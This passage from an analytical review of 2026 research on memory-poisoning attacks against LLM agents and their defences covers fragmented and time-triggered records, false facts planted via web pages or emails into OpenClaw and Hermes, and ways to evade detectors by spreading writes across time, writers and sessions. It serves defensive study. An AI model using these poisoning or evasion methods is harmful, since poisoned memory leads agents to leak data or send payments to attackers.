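Source-weighted retrieval barely helped at L1 and L3, but it reduced L2 corruption to 17.0%, lower than the consistency check's 22.5%. Source weighting multiplies each record's relevance score by a fixed weight: 1.0 for background memory, 0.7 for user input, 0.4 for tool results and 0.3 for messages from other agents. An L1 or L3 attack succeeds if its one record still ranks among the top three. An L2 attack may need two or three of those places, so it can fail if a single background record moves up into one of them.

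When each family counts equally, L2 corruption was 13.1% under source weighting (95% confidence interval 9.2% to 17.5%) and 22.7% under the consistency check (17.8% to 28.1%). Source weighting is therefore probably better in this setup, but its advantage may depend on the agent retrieving only three records. L2 corruption rose sharply when Gao and colleagues let an agent with no defence retrieve more.

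They found a similar effect in Mem0, a memory system for agents, when they filled it with up to 500 records and no defence. With GPT-5 and 500 records, L2 corruption was 8.1% when the search compared only meaning and 40.7% when it also compared words. The search method affected fragments more than most of the gates in the main test did. L3 corruption was 32.3% and 49.7% under the same two search methods, so a large store buried single records less effectively than fragments.

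### Removing records to see what they did

A corrupted reply doesn't show which record caused it. To find out, Gao and colleagues ran the agent on a task, removed the attacker's record from the retrieved set and ran the same task again. The model, prompt, settings and other records stayed the same. If $s_p(r)$ measures how closely a reply $r$ matches the attacker's answer, the effect of record $i$ is

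$$\Delta_i = s_p(r) - s_p(r_{-i})$$

where $r_{-i}$ is the reply without that record. For fragments, they also removed two records together and compared the joint effect with the separate ones:

$$\Omega_{ij} = \Delta_i + \Delta_j - \Delta_{ij}$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the effect of removing both. Suppose the reply scores 1 with both fragments present and 0 with neither. There are three simple possibilities:

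| How the two fragments work | $\Delta_i$ | $\Delta_j$ | $\Delta_{ij}$ | $\Omega_{ij}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The attack needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Each independently adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A positive value means the fragments depend on each other, while a negative value means either one can replace the other, as with two copies of the same false claim.

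In the experiments, removing the L2 fragments together lowered the score by 0.478 on average, and $\Omega$ was 0.176. This partly supports the claim that the fragments work in combination. If every attack had needed both fragments, $\Omega$ would have equalled the joint effect, assuming that both averages cover the same cases. In some L2 cases, one fragment probably did much of the harm by itself. This could be true of the deployment example, where the third note contains the attacker's address and the other two only make the agent more likely to use it.

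For L3, Gao and colleagues compared a record's effect in its intended context with its effect in an ordinary one. The effect averaged 0.414 in the intended context, 0.242 more than in the ordinary one. Subtracting gives 0.172 for ordinary contexts, so these records were less active there but not completely dormant.

Removing the records usually corrected the reply. Of the replies that were initially corrupted, 95.7% became correct at L1, 88.9% at L2 and 92.2% at L3. The results were slightly better when the researchers deleted the records from the store and let the agent search again, so other stored records did not corrupt the replies in their place.

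*MemAudit* (2026) uses the same idea to clean a store after an agent has done something harmful. It replays the event repeatedly, leaving out a different retrieved memory each time, and ranks the memories by their effect. The last row of the table shows a weakness in removing one record at a time. If an attacker stores the same claim twice, removing either copy changes nothing, so both appear harmless. *MemAudit* adds a second score for memories that fit badly with the rest of the store, which may catch some of these copies.

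#### Where the attacks stopped

Gao and colleagues also traced each poisoned case through the write-time defences. At L1, the gates blocked 40.2% of cases, while in 25.8% the record got through, reached the model and moved the reply towards the attacker's answer. At L3, the record got through and moved the reply in 47.2% of cases.

The most common outcome for fragments, in 38.6% of L2 cases, was that the gate admitted all of them but the agent did not retrieve them together. When the agent did retrieve them together, they moved its reply towards the attacker's answer 83.6% of the time. Some of the protection against fragments credited to gates in the first table therefore came from incomplete retrieval, and an agent that reads more of its memory would lose that protection.

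These figures average write-time defences of very different quality. The model judge left 17.8% of cases corrupted overall, while a filter that rejects statistically unusual text left 58.6%. The audit is therefore more useful for comparing the three levels than for predicting how one good gate would perform.

### How far the blind spot is structural

L3 has the highest corruption rate under most of the defences, which seems to support the claim that gates cannot detect harm that depends on a later context. But L3 also had by far the highest rate with no defence. Dividing each defence's rate by the undefended one gives the share of corruption that remained, and subtracting that from 100% gives the share that the defence removed:

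| Defence | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write-time consistency check | 89% | 56% | 64% |
| Language model judging each write | 73% | 57% | 75% |
| Memory sanitisation | 82% | 42% | 52% |
| Combined defence | 91% | 77% | 82% |

By this measure, all four defences were worst at stopping fragments. The model judge removed 75% of L3 corruption and 73% of L1 corruption, so waiting for a later context gave the attacker no advantage against it. The judge was a small model, Qwen3-8B, given only the record, the record's source and a shortened summary of existing memory.

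The judge could do this because some L3 records state their harmful rule openly. The note about the financial report names the report, the action and the outside address, so a reader can find it suspicious before the end of the month. The reader still can't tell whether the person who wrote it had the authority to send company reports to that address, since a real auditor might need a copy. The sanitiser faced the same uncertainty in the shared Slack workspace, where a rule might have come from someone entitled to set it.

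The blind spot for L3 therefore depends on the type of record. A gate can recognise many conditional rules and request confirmation of any that send data outside the company. Fragments are harder to detect because a harmless-looking sentence may contain no clue.

The selection of cases also affects the comparison between levels. Reviewers examined 2,575 candidates, rejected 1,007 and marked 726 for major repairs. Most of the rejected cases were at L1, often because a gate would have detected them too easily. Most of the cases needing repair were at L2, often because the fragments did not combine to produce the intended harm. The remaining L1 cases are therefore harder to detect than typical direct attacks, and the L2 cases are more effective than an attacker's first attempts would be. The benchmark may understate how much better gates do on crude direct attacks than on fragmented ones, and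 its 51.7% corruption rate for undefended fragments is not an estimate of how often such attacks would work in practice.

#### True records that still mislead

*MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer example of harm that no single record contains. Its agent reads a series of past experiences and writes a general policy into memory. In some tests, every experience is authentic and had a good outcome, and the researchers change only which experiences the agent keeps or the order in which it processes them.

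If two runs contain the same records in a different order, a gate that judges each record by its text will make the same decisions in both, so it cannot distinguish a harmful order from a harmless one. Pan and colleagues counted only tasks that the agent completed correctly both without memory and with clean memory. In tests on those tasks with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the harmful order led to the unwanted behaviour 56.8% of the time.

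The defences that judge records individually made almost no difference. Memory sanitisation lowered the rate for harmful ordering from 56.8% to 55.2% and left the rate for harmful selection at 68.9%. A language model acting as judge lowered them to 53.6% and 68.2%. This is expected if each record looks harmless on its own, but sanitisation also left the rate unchanged, at 31.7%, when the researchers wrote the harmful content directly into memory. So its poor results in *MemForm* must come partly from a detector that misses this kind of content.

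*A-MemGuard*, a defence that checks a memory against related ones before the agent acts on it, reduced the rate for harmful ordering to 21.4%, but the rate for harmful selection rose slightly to 69.9%. Comparing the remaining records with each other reveals little if the experience that would have corrected them is missing.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash kept the correct behaviour in 96.2% of tests when it could learn from the full set of experiences, compared with 28.8% for the harmful selection. A write gate also selects what an agent remembers, so wrongly refusing the few records that show where a policy fails could have the same effect, even with no false record in the store. Pan and colleagues did not test this, but it is a reason to examine which harmless records a gate refuses as well as how many.

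Newer models still had the problem. In multiple-choice tests, the rate averaged over all five kinds of manipulation ranged from 35.2% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 84.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Pan and colleagues controlled the agent's experiences directly, so these figures measure the effect of harmfully arranged experiences, not how difficult it would be for an outsider to arrange them.

### Looking at several records together

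If records are harmful only in combination, a defence can examine them as a group when the agent retrieves them. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) recommends this kind of monitoring. In the paper's tests, the checks on stored history, sources and instructions all failed to flag false claims that were split across harmless-looking fragments. Whether the fragments changed the model's behaviour depended on the model and on how the researchers had constructed the fragments.

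Deshmukh, Das and Kiran (2026), in *MemShield*, use information about the records instead of their text. Their detector looks at the group of records that the agent retrieves for a query and computes three features. One is the share of pairs written close together in time. Another measures how often the same writer appears:

$$\phi_3 = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different writers}}{\text{number of records}}$$

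The third is the largest share of records that come from the same context, such as a single session.

In a worked example, an agent retrieves four records to answer a question about food. One writer stored three of them within four seconds in the same session, and all three give the same wrong answer. The fourth is a genuine definition from another source, stored much earlier. Three of the six pairs are close in time, a share of 0.50. Two writers stored the four records, so $\phi_3$ is also 0.50, and the same-context share is 0.75. The detector combines these into a score of 0.91, above its threshold of 0.78, and flags the group without calling a language model.

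Groups below the threshold go to a language model that judges each record separately. On its own, this judge caught an average of 38% of the poisoned groups, and none with Mistral-7B. The three features alone caught 99%, as did the full system. The full system also flagged 9.6% of clean groups.

That false positive rate of 9.6% is higher than the bound of about 8.2% that Deshmukh and Das give for the whole system in the *MemShield* abstract. The bound comes from how the judge's threshold was set on clean examples, and it covers only the judge. The first detector adds more false alarms, because its threshold is the 95th percentile of clean scores and about 5% of clean groups should exceed it. Together, the two could flag up to about 13% of clean groups, which is consistent with the reported rate.

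#### What writer and timing can miss

*MemShield* partly answers the objection to single-record gates, since it uses evidence that no individual record contains. But its worked example is three copies of one claim, any of which might be enough to mislead the agent. By the removal test, these records are redundant, while the fragments in *MemPoison* are meant to depend on each other. An attacker already has to deliver fragments in separate interactions, and can leave days between them. *MemShield*'s 99% recall against coordinated copies therefore does not show how well it would do against L2.

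The tests with attackers who try to avoid detection are more relevant. Recall fell to 87% when the attacker spread the writes over time, to 73% when the attacker used different writers, and to 47% when the attacker disguised time, writer and context together. Deshmukh and colleagues say the last kind of attack is outside the system's scope because it no longer leaves a signal between records. But the harmful content is still spread over several records, so the user needs protection from it.

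Using several writers may not be difficult for the attacker assumed in the abstract, who controls a few accounts. A stronger attacker might falsify the records of who wrote what. Xiong and colleagues, whose write gate also relies on these records, say their evaluation does not cover forged ones.

An honest user's records can also look coordinated. If someone stores four notes about a project in one session and the agent later retrieves all four, every pair is close in time, $\phi_3$ is 0.75 and the same-context share is 1. Each value is at least as high as in the poisoned example. The 9.6% false positive rate was measured on the clean groups in the test, and a personal assistant with one user might produce many more false alarms. Its designers could raise the threshold, but then the detector would miss more attacks.

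Comparing the content of records doesn't depend on who wrote them or when, but an attacker can influence that comparison too. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that a defence that looks for unusual entries can fail if the attacker plants so many similar ones that they become normal. *MemShield* does better against larger groups, with recall rising from 73% for two poisoned records in a group to 100% for four or more. A system that used both content and origin would force the attacker to choose between a few records that contradict the rest of memory and many records whose origins look alike.

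Neither comparison helps much when the attacker needs only one record and the store contains nothing relevant to compare it with. *MemShield* explicitly excludes single-record attacks, which make up about four fifths of the cases in *MemPoison*. For these attacks, a gate still has to check the record using its text, its source and the agent's existing knowledge.

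## How two personal assistants write to memory, and what detectors miss

In the *MemPoison* tests, each gate received a finished record and stored or refused it. In a working assistant, the language model first chooses what to record, and text from a web page or an email can influence that choice. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) studied this step in OpenClaw and Hermes, two open-source personal assistants that keep their memory in text files.

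Harmful content from outside reached the memory of both assistants. Detectors built to catch malicious instructions missed much of it, especially when it read like an ordinary fact. Dash and colleagues conclude that defences belong on the write path, between deciding to remember something and storing it. They may be right, but they didn't test a defence there. They measured how well detectors judge incoming text by its wording, and a write gate that reads only the text of a record would also have trouble recognising harmful content that looks like an ordinary fact.

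### Four ways into memory

Dash and colleagues distinguish four write channels by what starts the write and what determines its content.

In an *explicit instruction-executed write*, some text tells the agent to remember something and the agent stores it. This channel is meant to serve the user, but the model receives the user's words and a web page's text in one continuous input, so it can mistake an instruction in the page for one from the user.

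In a *system prompt-driven write*, the agent follows a standing policy in its system prompt, the developer's fixed instructions to the model. The policy may say only to save relevant or important information, in which case the agent judges everything it reads by that vague standard.

In a *compaction-driven write*, the model condenses the conversation history and saves the result when the conversation becomes too long or the session ends. Its instructions typically don't tell it to separate the user's statements from text in a document, so a repeated claim can look important regardless of its source.

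In an *experience-to-procedure write*, the agent turns a task it has just finished into a skill, a saved procedure for similar tasks. Hermes does this, but the version of OpenClaw in the study did not. A harmful skill is more serious than a harmful note because the agent carries out its steps. Hermes also revises its skills after using them and treats steps that ran without an error as validated. Dash and colleagues argue that this would entrench a harmful step over time, but their tests include only one later session and don't measure that effect.

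The same sentence can reach memory by any of these routes. Suppose a user asks for help with a supplier's handbook that gives a delivery time of ten days. The agent might save that figure because the user asked it to, because its policy is to keep useful facts, because the figure survived compaction, or as part of a procedure for placing orders.

Dash and colleagues say that none of the four channels has a check between the agent's decision and storage, but this is doubtful for Hermes. Nous Research's *Persistent Memory*, the documentation for Hermes's built-in memory, describes a scan that blocks entries with known signs of prompt injection or credential theft. Repo Explainer's *Hermes Agent*, a third-party guide, described a similar scan in March 2026, before the study appeared, so the scan may have been active during the tests. Dash and colleagues don't mention it. The scan looks for patterns,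 so a false statement in ordinary language would pass.

Hermes also has a setting, off by default, that holds new memories and skills until the user approves them. A user could easily reject a false note about their own preferences but might approve one about a company's procedures.

### MPBench and its two measures

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. Each case places one harmful message in something the assistant reads during an ordinary task, such as a file or an email. The attacker cannot open the memory, change the system prompt or send messages as the user. Dash and colleagues also exclude memory shared by several users. Nous Research warns against running two agents on one Hermes memory directory, because the agents' entries can build on each other and produce content that neither agent nor the user wrote.

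Both assistants ran on GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, with default prompts and memory settings. After each task, a second language model compared the stored entries with the instruction the attacker wanted to plant. A match counted as a harmful write. A new session then put a related question to the assistant, and the judge checked whether the response reflected the planted instruction. This later influence is measured only in cases with a harmful write, so the share of all cases in which both happened is

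$$P(\text{stored and influenced}) = P(\text{stored}) \times P(\text{influenced} \mid \text{stored})$$

The paper calls the write rate the "attack success rate", but a stored note does no harm until it affects a response. The table gives both published rates and their product.

| Type of harmful input | OpenClaw: stored | Influence, if stored | Both | Hermes: stored | Influence, if stored | Both |
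|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that waits for a common reply from the user | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
| False statement presented as fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
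| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a saved skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | – |
| Average of the types | 34.3% | 17.4% | – | 66.7% | 64.7% | – |

The write rate can be a poor predictor of eventual harm. OpenClaw stored the instruction that waits for a reply almost four times as often as the direct instruction, but the two influenced later behaviour in nearly the same share of all cases, 9.4% and 8.1%.

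Across the five types that apply to both assistants, harmful content entered memory and influenced a later response in about 5.3% of cases on OpenClaw and 44.0% on Hermes. Hermes stored harmful content twice as often, and what it stored was nearly four times as likely to influence a later response, so more of the gap arose after storage than during it.

Hermes stored inputs with an obvious marker, such as a command to remember something, about as often as inputs that read like ordinary information (68% and 69% across the five shared types). Once stored, the marked content influenced 82% of later responses, and the ordinary-looking content influenced 39%. A planted command usually specifies what the agent should do, while a false fact matters only if the agent uses it in its answer.

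The paper describes no matching sessions without the harmful note, so some responses may have reflected the attacker's instruction by coincidence. Three of OpenClaw's five write rates don't match any whole number of cases out of 600, the size of each group, so some runs are probably missing. For the skill cases, a write rate of 58.33% means 140 of 240, but no whole number out of 140 gives the other rate, 61.67%. That rate matches 148 of 240, so it may cover all the skill cases rather than only the successful writes, and multiplying the two rates could be wrong.

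Dash and colleagues also simulated part of the delivery. For email, Slack and web browsing, the program put the harmful text beside the user's request, in a block labelled as external data, with a warning not to trust it. The warning could make an agent more careful than it would be with a real web page. But the agent always received the text, whereas in normal use it might never open the page. They say the method of delivery doesn't affect the agent's behaviour but give no separate results to confirm this.

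### Why Hermes did worse

Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to Hermes's permissive write policy, its low compaction limit and its automatic loading of memory. They didn't vary these settings one at a time on the same assistant, so the explanations rest on how well they fit the results and the software.

The difference in write rates between Hermes and OpenClaw is consistent with Hermes's write policy, which is to save preferences, facts about the user's systems and notes on completed work without waiting for a request. The rates differ most for false statements presented as facts, at 64.5% on Hermes and 8.3% on OpenClaw. Whether an agent saves these statements depends most on its own judgement of what is worth keeping.

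Dash and colleagues say that Hermes compacts its memory at 2,200 characters, a threshold that harmful input reaches easily. But according to Nous Research, 2,200 characters is the maximum size of one memory file, and Hermes does not compact that file automatically. When a new entry would exceed the limit, the program returns an error and the agent has to shorten or remove something first. The version in the study may have worked differently. Even so, a compaction-driven write is defined by the point at which a long conversation has to be condensed, which is separate from the size limit on a memory file.

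Automatic loading could explain why stored content influenced Hermes so much. Hermes copies its memory files into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a harmful note is in the model's context whatever the user asks. Dash and colleagues say that OpenClaw, by contrast, reads memory only when the agent calls a search tool. But OpenClaw's *Memory Overview* (2026) says that in April, the main memory file and the notes from that day and the day before loaded at the start of every direct-message session. Only older notes needed a search.

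A harmful note could therefore have loaded automatically on OpenClaw too, depending on which file held it and how the test started the second session, neither of which the paper reports. If most of the notes did load, something else must explain why they had so little effect.

#### The same assistants with other models

The study's other main limit is that it used only one model, and a later benchmark suggests that this matters. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both assistants with three other models on 310 cases. It counted an attack as complete only if the harmful content entered memory, the agent recalled it and acted on it, and the action left a specified trace, such as a message at a simulated outside service. The table gives the share of all cases in which the attack was complete, with each assistant using its built-in memory.

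| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0% | 64.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.1% | 60.0% |

The averages are 52.5% for OpenClaw and 53.1% for Hermes, so the eightfold gap in MPBench does not appear here. With two of the three models, harmful content persisted more often on OpenClaw than on Hermes.

The absolute rates from the two benchmarks aren't comparable. In *MemSecBench*, the harmful content can arrive as a direct instruction from the user's side of the conversation, which MPBench rules out. The later tasks in *MemSecBench* also contain cues that make recall likely. In the example that Chen and colleagues describe in detail, the task asks the agent to search its memory. If OpenClaw did better in MPBench because it read a harmful note only when it searched, tasks like this would remove that advantage. The results are compatible with the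 automatic-loading explanation, but they suggest that OpenClaw's low rates depend heavily on the model and the later task.

### What the detectors caught

Dash and colleagues tested four defences against prompt injection on the incoming text. PIGuard and CommandSans use small language models with 86 million and 279 million parameters, DataFilter uses an 8-billion-parameter model, and PromptArmor uses Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the defences for memory poisoning, and arrows in the table show the change.

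| Defence | All harmful inputs caught | Explicit markers | Reads as ordinary facts | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38% → 48% | 52% → 48% | 18% → 47% | 0.3% → 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23% | 29% | 11% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 52% → 61% | 68% → 73% | 28% → 43% | 45.0% → 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 68% → 62% | 84% → 74% | 43% → 42% | 1.0% → 2.7% |

PromptArmor was the best of the four detectors without adaptation. It caught 68% of the harmful inputs and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. It caught 84% of the harmful inputs with explicit markers but only 43% of those that read as ordinary facts. In this test, DataFilter flagged harmless inputs more than twice as often as harmful ones.

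A prompt-injection detector looks for text meant to direct the model, such as a command to save something. It can miss a false statement about a company's procedures, which contains no instruction. Such a statement is harmful because it is untrue or because an outsider wrote it, and as with the fragments in *MemPoison*, the wording may not show either problem.

In Dash and colleagues' test, PromptArmor flagged 43% of such inputs and 1% of the harmless ones. By the bound on text-only gates in the discussion of *MemPoison*, the two sets of texts must therefore differ by at least about 41 percentage points. For the inputs tested, this contradicts Dash and colleagues' stronger claim that such inputs are indistinguishable from legitimate content.

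The subject of the attacks may explain why. MPBench's attackers pursue goals such as stealing credentials or bypassing authentication, and a large model can flag a note about login details as suspicious even if it contains no command. A false delivery date might be harder to detect. The harmless examples include legitimate memory writes, but Dash and colleagues don't describe pairing each attack with a true statement on the same subject. The false-alarm rate for genuine notices about login procedures could be much higher than 1%.

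The split between marked and ordinary-looking inputs is also less clear than the table shows. Repeated claims count as marked attacks, but the instructions for generating them allow some to blend into the surrounding document, so the 84% may include attacks with few explicit signs.

#### What retraining changed

Retraining changed two of the three defences a lot. Dash and colleagues conclude that it brought no meaningful improvement, but this is a fair description only of the third, PromptArmor.

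Training on examples of memory poisoning evidently helped both PIGuard and CommandSans. PIGuard's detection of ordinary-looking inputs rose from 18% to 47%, but its overall detection rate rose by only nine points because it caught slightly fewer marked inputs. It also flagged about 5% of harmless text after the training. CommandSans improved on every measure, and its false positive rate fell from 45% to about 9%.

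All three adapted defences still missed more than half of the ordinary-looking inputs. They detected between 42% and 47%, a range narrow enough to suggest a common limit. More training data or information about the source might raise that limit, but the study can't show which would.

The test was probably small. The paper doesn't give a sample size, but most of its percentages fit a sample of 300 harmful and 300 harmless inputs. PromptArmor's 1% false-alarm rate would then come from three false alarms and have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2% to 2.9%. If one in 100 incoming texts were harmful, about three in five of PromptArmor's alarms would be false at its measured rates.

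The detection rates also don't show how many harmful writes would remain with a detector in place, because Dash and colleagues tested the detectors separately from the assistants. A detector might mostly catch inputs that the assistant would have ignored, or it might catch the ones most likely to reach memory.

### Whether the write path is a better place

Dash and colleagues argue that a defence can detect a false policy only by comparing it with what the agent is authorised to store and act on, so the defence should be on the write path. The comparison is a good idea, but it needs information about authority. Moving a text classifier from the input to the write path doesn't supply any, because the classifier still processes the same sentence. If Hermes's pattern scan was active during the tests, it was a gate on the write path, as they recommend, and harmful content still entered memory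 in two thirds of cases.

A write gate can check things that an input detector can't, such as whether a proposed record matches its source document. Chen and colleagues describe an attacker who puts a payment instruction in a supplier's document, with a statement that the procedure is valid only until the end of June. The agent saves the payment details without the date. In July, it recalls them as a permanent rule and sends money to an obsolete account. To stop this attack, an input detector would have to flag a temporary payment procedure, which could be genuine. A gate that compared the record with the document could detect that the date was missing.

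OpenClaw's *Memory overview* already advises the agent to record when such a note expires and, where it matters, who it came from, but the program doesn't enforce this.

There is room for a better check when content is written to memory. Across all 24 combinations of assistant, model and memory system in *MemSecBench*, harmful content persisted in 84.2% of cases. Agents recalled it in 76.1% and adopted it in 53.7%. The largest drop came when the agent decided whether to act on what it had recalled, after the content was already in memory.

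Dash and colleagues propose tighter rules on what an agent may store, records of where each entry came from, and monitoring of entries after storage, but they tested none of these. Their evidence for tighter rules is the comparison between OpenClaw and Hermes, but the two assistants also differ in other ways and had about equal results in *MemSecBench*.

Monitoring after storage would need a way to repair the harmful entries it finds, and repair can also do damage. Chen and colleagues asked agents with contaminated memory to clean it up, without naming the harmful entry. The agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. A monitor that identified the exact entry might do better. These results are still a reason to stop a harmful record before it mixes with others, if the gate can recognise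 it.

#### OpenClaw's change of design

By late July 2026, OpenClaw had documented a memory system that handles content according to its origin. *Memory architecture* states the principle: "The write path is the security boundary." Each piece of indexed memory has a label outside its text that records whether it came from the owner, the agent's work on the owner's material, an untrusted source or the system itself. Untrusted content can be stored and searched, but the background process that updates the main memory file excludes it before any model processes it.

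After a tool returns text from the web, everything the agent writes until the user's next message is also labelled untrusted. The label therefore applies to a false policy from a web page, however ordinary it sounds, and to a true and useful fact from the same page.

This would avoid the weakness of the four detectors, but only for sources that the software labels correctly. Tools must declare when their results come from the network, and reading a local file doesn't count as a network result. If a user downloads a document and asks the agent to read it, the agent's notes can still be labelled as work on the owner's material. MPBench includes cases like this, where the agent opens a file containing the harmful text. OpenClaw's *Provenance* also acknowledges that the exclusions don't stop a tool with file access from writing to memory directly, and it doesn't claim immunity to poisoning.

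OpenClaw's documentation reports no tests of the new design against attacks, so it is not yet known how much the design would lower the 34% write rate. Running MPBench on the old and new versions with the same model would provide the comparison needed to test Dash and colleagues' conclusion. If origin labels work as intended, the rate should fall sharply for harmful text that arrives through a web tool and much less for harmful text in a local file.

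## Admitting records by trust and evidence

OpenClaw's origin labels sort records by where they came from. A gate can also check what supports a record, such as a correct answer, a second source or the rest of the agents' memory. Systems using each of these kinds of support appeared in 2026. All of them perform badly when the support is missing, which is often the case in ordinary use.

### A trust score for a clinical agent

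*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, published in January 2026 by Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, introduced the memory sanitiser that later stopped more than half of the corruption in the *MemPoison* tests. Their agent answers questions about hospital records, and all the staff share its memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who asks a normal question and adds a false statement that one patient's records have moved to another patient's number. If the agent saves the exchange, a doctor who later asks about the first patient may get the second patient's data.

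Each candidate record contains a question, some background knowledge and the code that answered it. A guard model gives the record a trust score between 0 and 1, based on whether the code is safe and relevant and whether its answer matches the known correct one. The program then adjusts the score using further checks. It compares the answer with the dataset's labels, can rerun the code in an isolated environment, and searches for dangerous code and for phrases typical of this attack. It saves the record only if the final score is high enough.

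At retrieval, the program lowers each record's score according to its age, drops records below a threshold and ranks the rest by similarity and trust. Sunil and colleagues expected this decay to make memory heal itself over time, but it lowers the scores of honest and harmful records at the same rate. A newly planted record would therefore have an advantage over an older honest one with the same starting score.

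They tested the sanitiser with 101 attack queries on each of two models. In each run, the same model served as agent and guard.

| | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate records | 23 | 151 |
| Records saved | 0 | 82 |
| Malicious records saved | 0 | 54 |
| Scores of rejected records | 0 to 0.40 | 0.28 to 0.40 |
| Scores of saved records | – | 1.0 for all |

The GPT-4o-mini run was so strict that memory stayed empty, while the Gemini-2.0-Flash run was so lax that two thirds of the saved records were malicious. Sunil and colleagues conclude that the trust threshold needs careful calibration, but they report no test of one model at several thresholds. A single threshold of 0.5 would produce both outcomes, so the fault was in the scores. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the 54 malicious records and the 28 harmless ones all scored 1.0, so no threshold could have separated them.

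Those perfect scores are also hard to reconcile with the published method. The list of suspicious phrases closely matches the wording of the paper's own example attack, so the pattern search should have lowered at least some of the 54 scores. In the GPT-4o-mini test, only two of the 101 attack queries appear among the records that the sanitiser blocked. The guard model probably stopped many of the others earlier, so the absence of malicious records is weak evidence that the trust score works.

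Refusing every record also weakens security, because it leaves memory empty and easier to attack. In separate tests without the sanitiser, the attack on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 62% of the time when memory was empty, and about 7% of the time when memory held six genuine records, two of them about the same patient. The genuine records took places in the search results that malicious ones would otherwise have filled.

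#### When nobody has the answer

The score depends on labels that few working systems have. A test dataset includes the correct answers, but hospital staff ask the agent questions because they don't have the answers yet. Without labels, the score would depend mainly on the guard model's assessment and the pattern search.

Lin and colleagues describe VerificAgent, in which people supply the missing verdict by auditing candidate memories before the program commits them to a fixed set. This is slow for an agent that writes many records a day. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking the effect of a record instead, by using a database that the agent cannot alter to verify any claim that a patient's number has changed. This check would probably have stopped the 54 records, but it works only for claims that a trusted database can settle.

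*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* responds directly to this kind of scoring. In its tests, *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that an attacker can earn high trust from a content-based score simply by sounding confident. It proposes that the source set an upper limit:

$$\text{trust} = \min(p, c)$$

Here $p$ is the trust due to the record's source and $c$ is the trust due to its content. If a web page has $p = 0.3$, even a convincing false claim from it cannot score above 0.3. The same limit applies when a trusted agent passes the claim on, for example in a summary of the page.

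This would protect the clinical agent less, because the attacker and the honest staff use the same channel. A limit low enough to exclude the attacker's records would also exclude the staff's. The hospital would need a narrower rule, such as letting staff save ways of answering questions but not changes to patients' identities.

### Holding a claim as evidence first

A gate that cannot check whether a record is true can wait for a second source. *Before It Persists* (Pandey, 2026), from IIT Roorkee and the memory company Mem0, presents SAGE-Mem, a system that separates evidence from belief. What the agent reads, including text in images, can enter memory as evidence. The system promotes it to belief only when its support is sufficient and independent, and nothing conflicts with it. At retrieval, a record's origin also affects what it may be used for.

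Independence is the most important of the three conditions. Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being true, and each source would report it 90% of the time if true and 10% if false. One source raises the chance to 50%, and a second independent source raises it to 90%. If the second source copied the first, the chance stays at 50%.

A defence that counts matching records without checking whether they are independent gets weaker as an attacker adds copies. *SAFE-Mem* (2026) tested A-MemGuard, which compares a memory with related ones, against paraphrased copies of a harmful claim. On GPT-4o-mini, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time with three copies and 68.1% with five. The writer and timing data that Deshmukh and colleagues use could expose some copies, but two websites that repeat the same press release would still look independent.

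#### Results in conversations and web browsing

Pandey added attacks to two existing benchmarks. LoCoMo-Adv uses long conversations, and MM-BrowseComp-Adv uses web browsing with five kinds of attack. The table gives results from the project page. MMA is a baseline that acts only at retrieval, and BrowseGuard-Extended applies stricter memory-write rules designed for browsing. Scores range from 0 to 1.

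| Benchmark and method | Attacks written | Attacks retrieved | Benign completion under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, MMA | 1.000 | 0.158 | 0.655 |
| Conversations, RSum | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.410 |
| Conversations, SAGE-Mem | 0.004 | 0.002 or less | 0.418 |
| Browsing, MMA | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Browsing, SAGE-Mem | 0.255 | 0.564 | 0.198 |
| Browsing, BrowseGuard-Extended | 0.037 | 0.369 | 0.095 |

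SAGE-Mem kept nearly all the attacks out of the conversations, but so did RSum, another baseline, with almost the same completion score. This benchmark therefore provides little evidence that SAGE-Mem's rule for promoting evidence to belief was what kept the attacks out. The abstract of *Before It Persists* gives completion scores of 0.460 for SAGE-Mem and 0.642 for the retrieval-time baseline. These differ from the scores on the project page but show the same kind of loss.

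In the browsing tests, agents retrieved attacks far more often than the system wrote them. With BrowseGuard-Extended, the retrieval rate was 36.9% and the write rate was 3.7%. The rates may differ because they use different totals, or because agents retrieved harmful content that the system held only as evidence. Pandey concludes that control over writing, more than filtering at retrieval, keeps contamination out of lasting memory. These results don't separate the effects of the two defences, because the reported retrieval rates come from the complete system. They do suggest that an agent can encounter a harmful claim that never becomes a belief.

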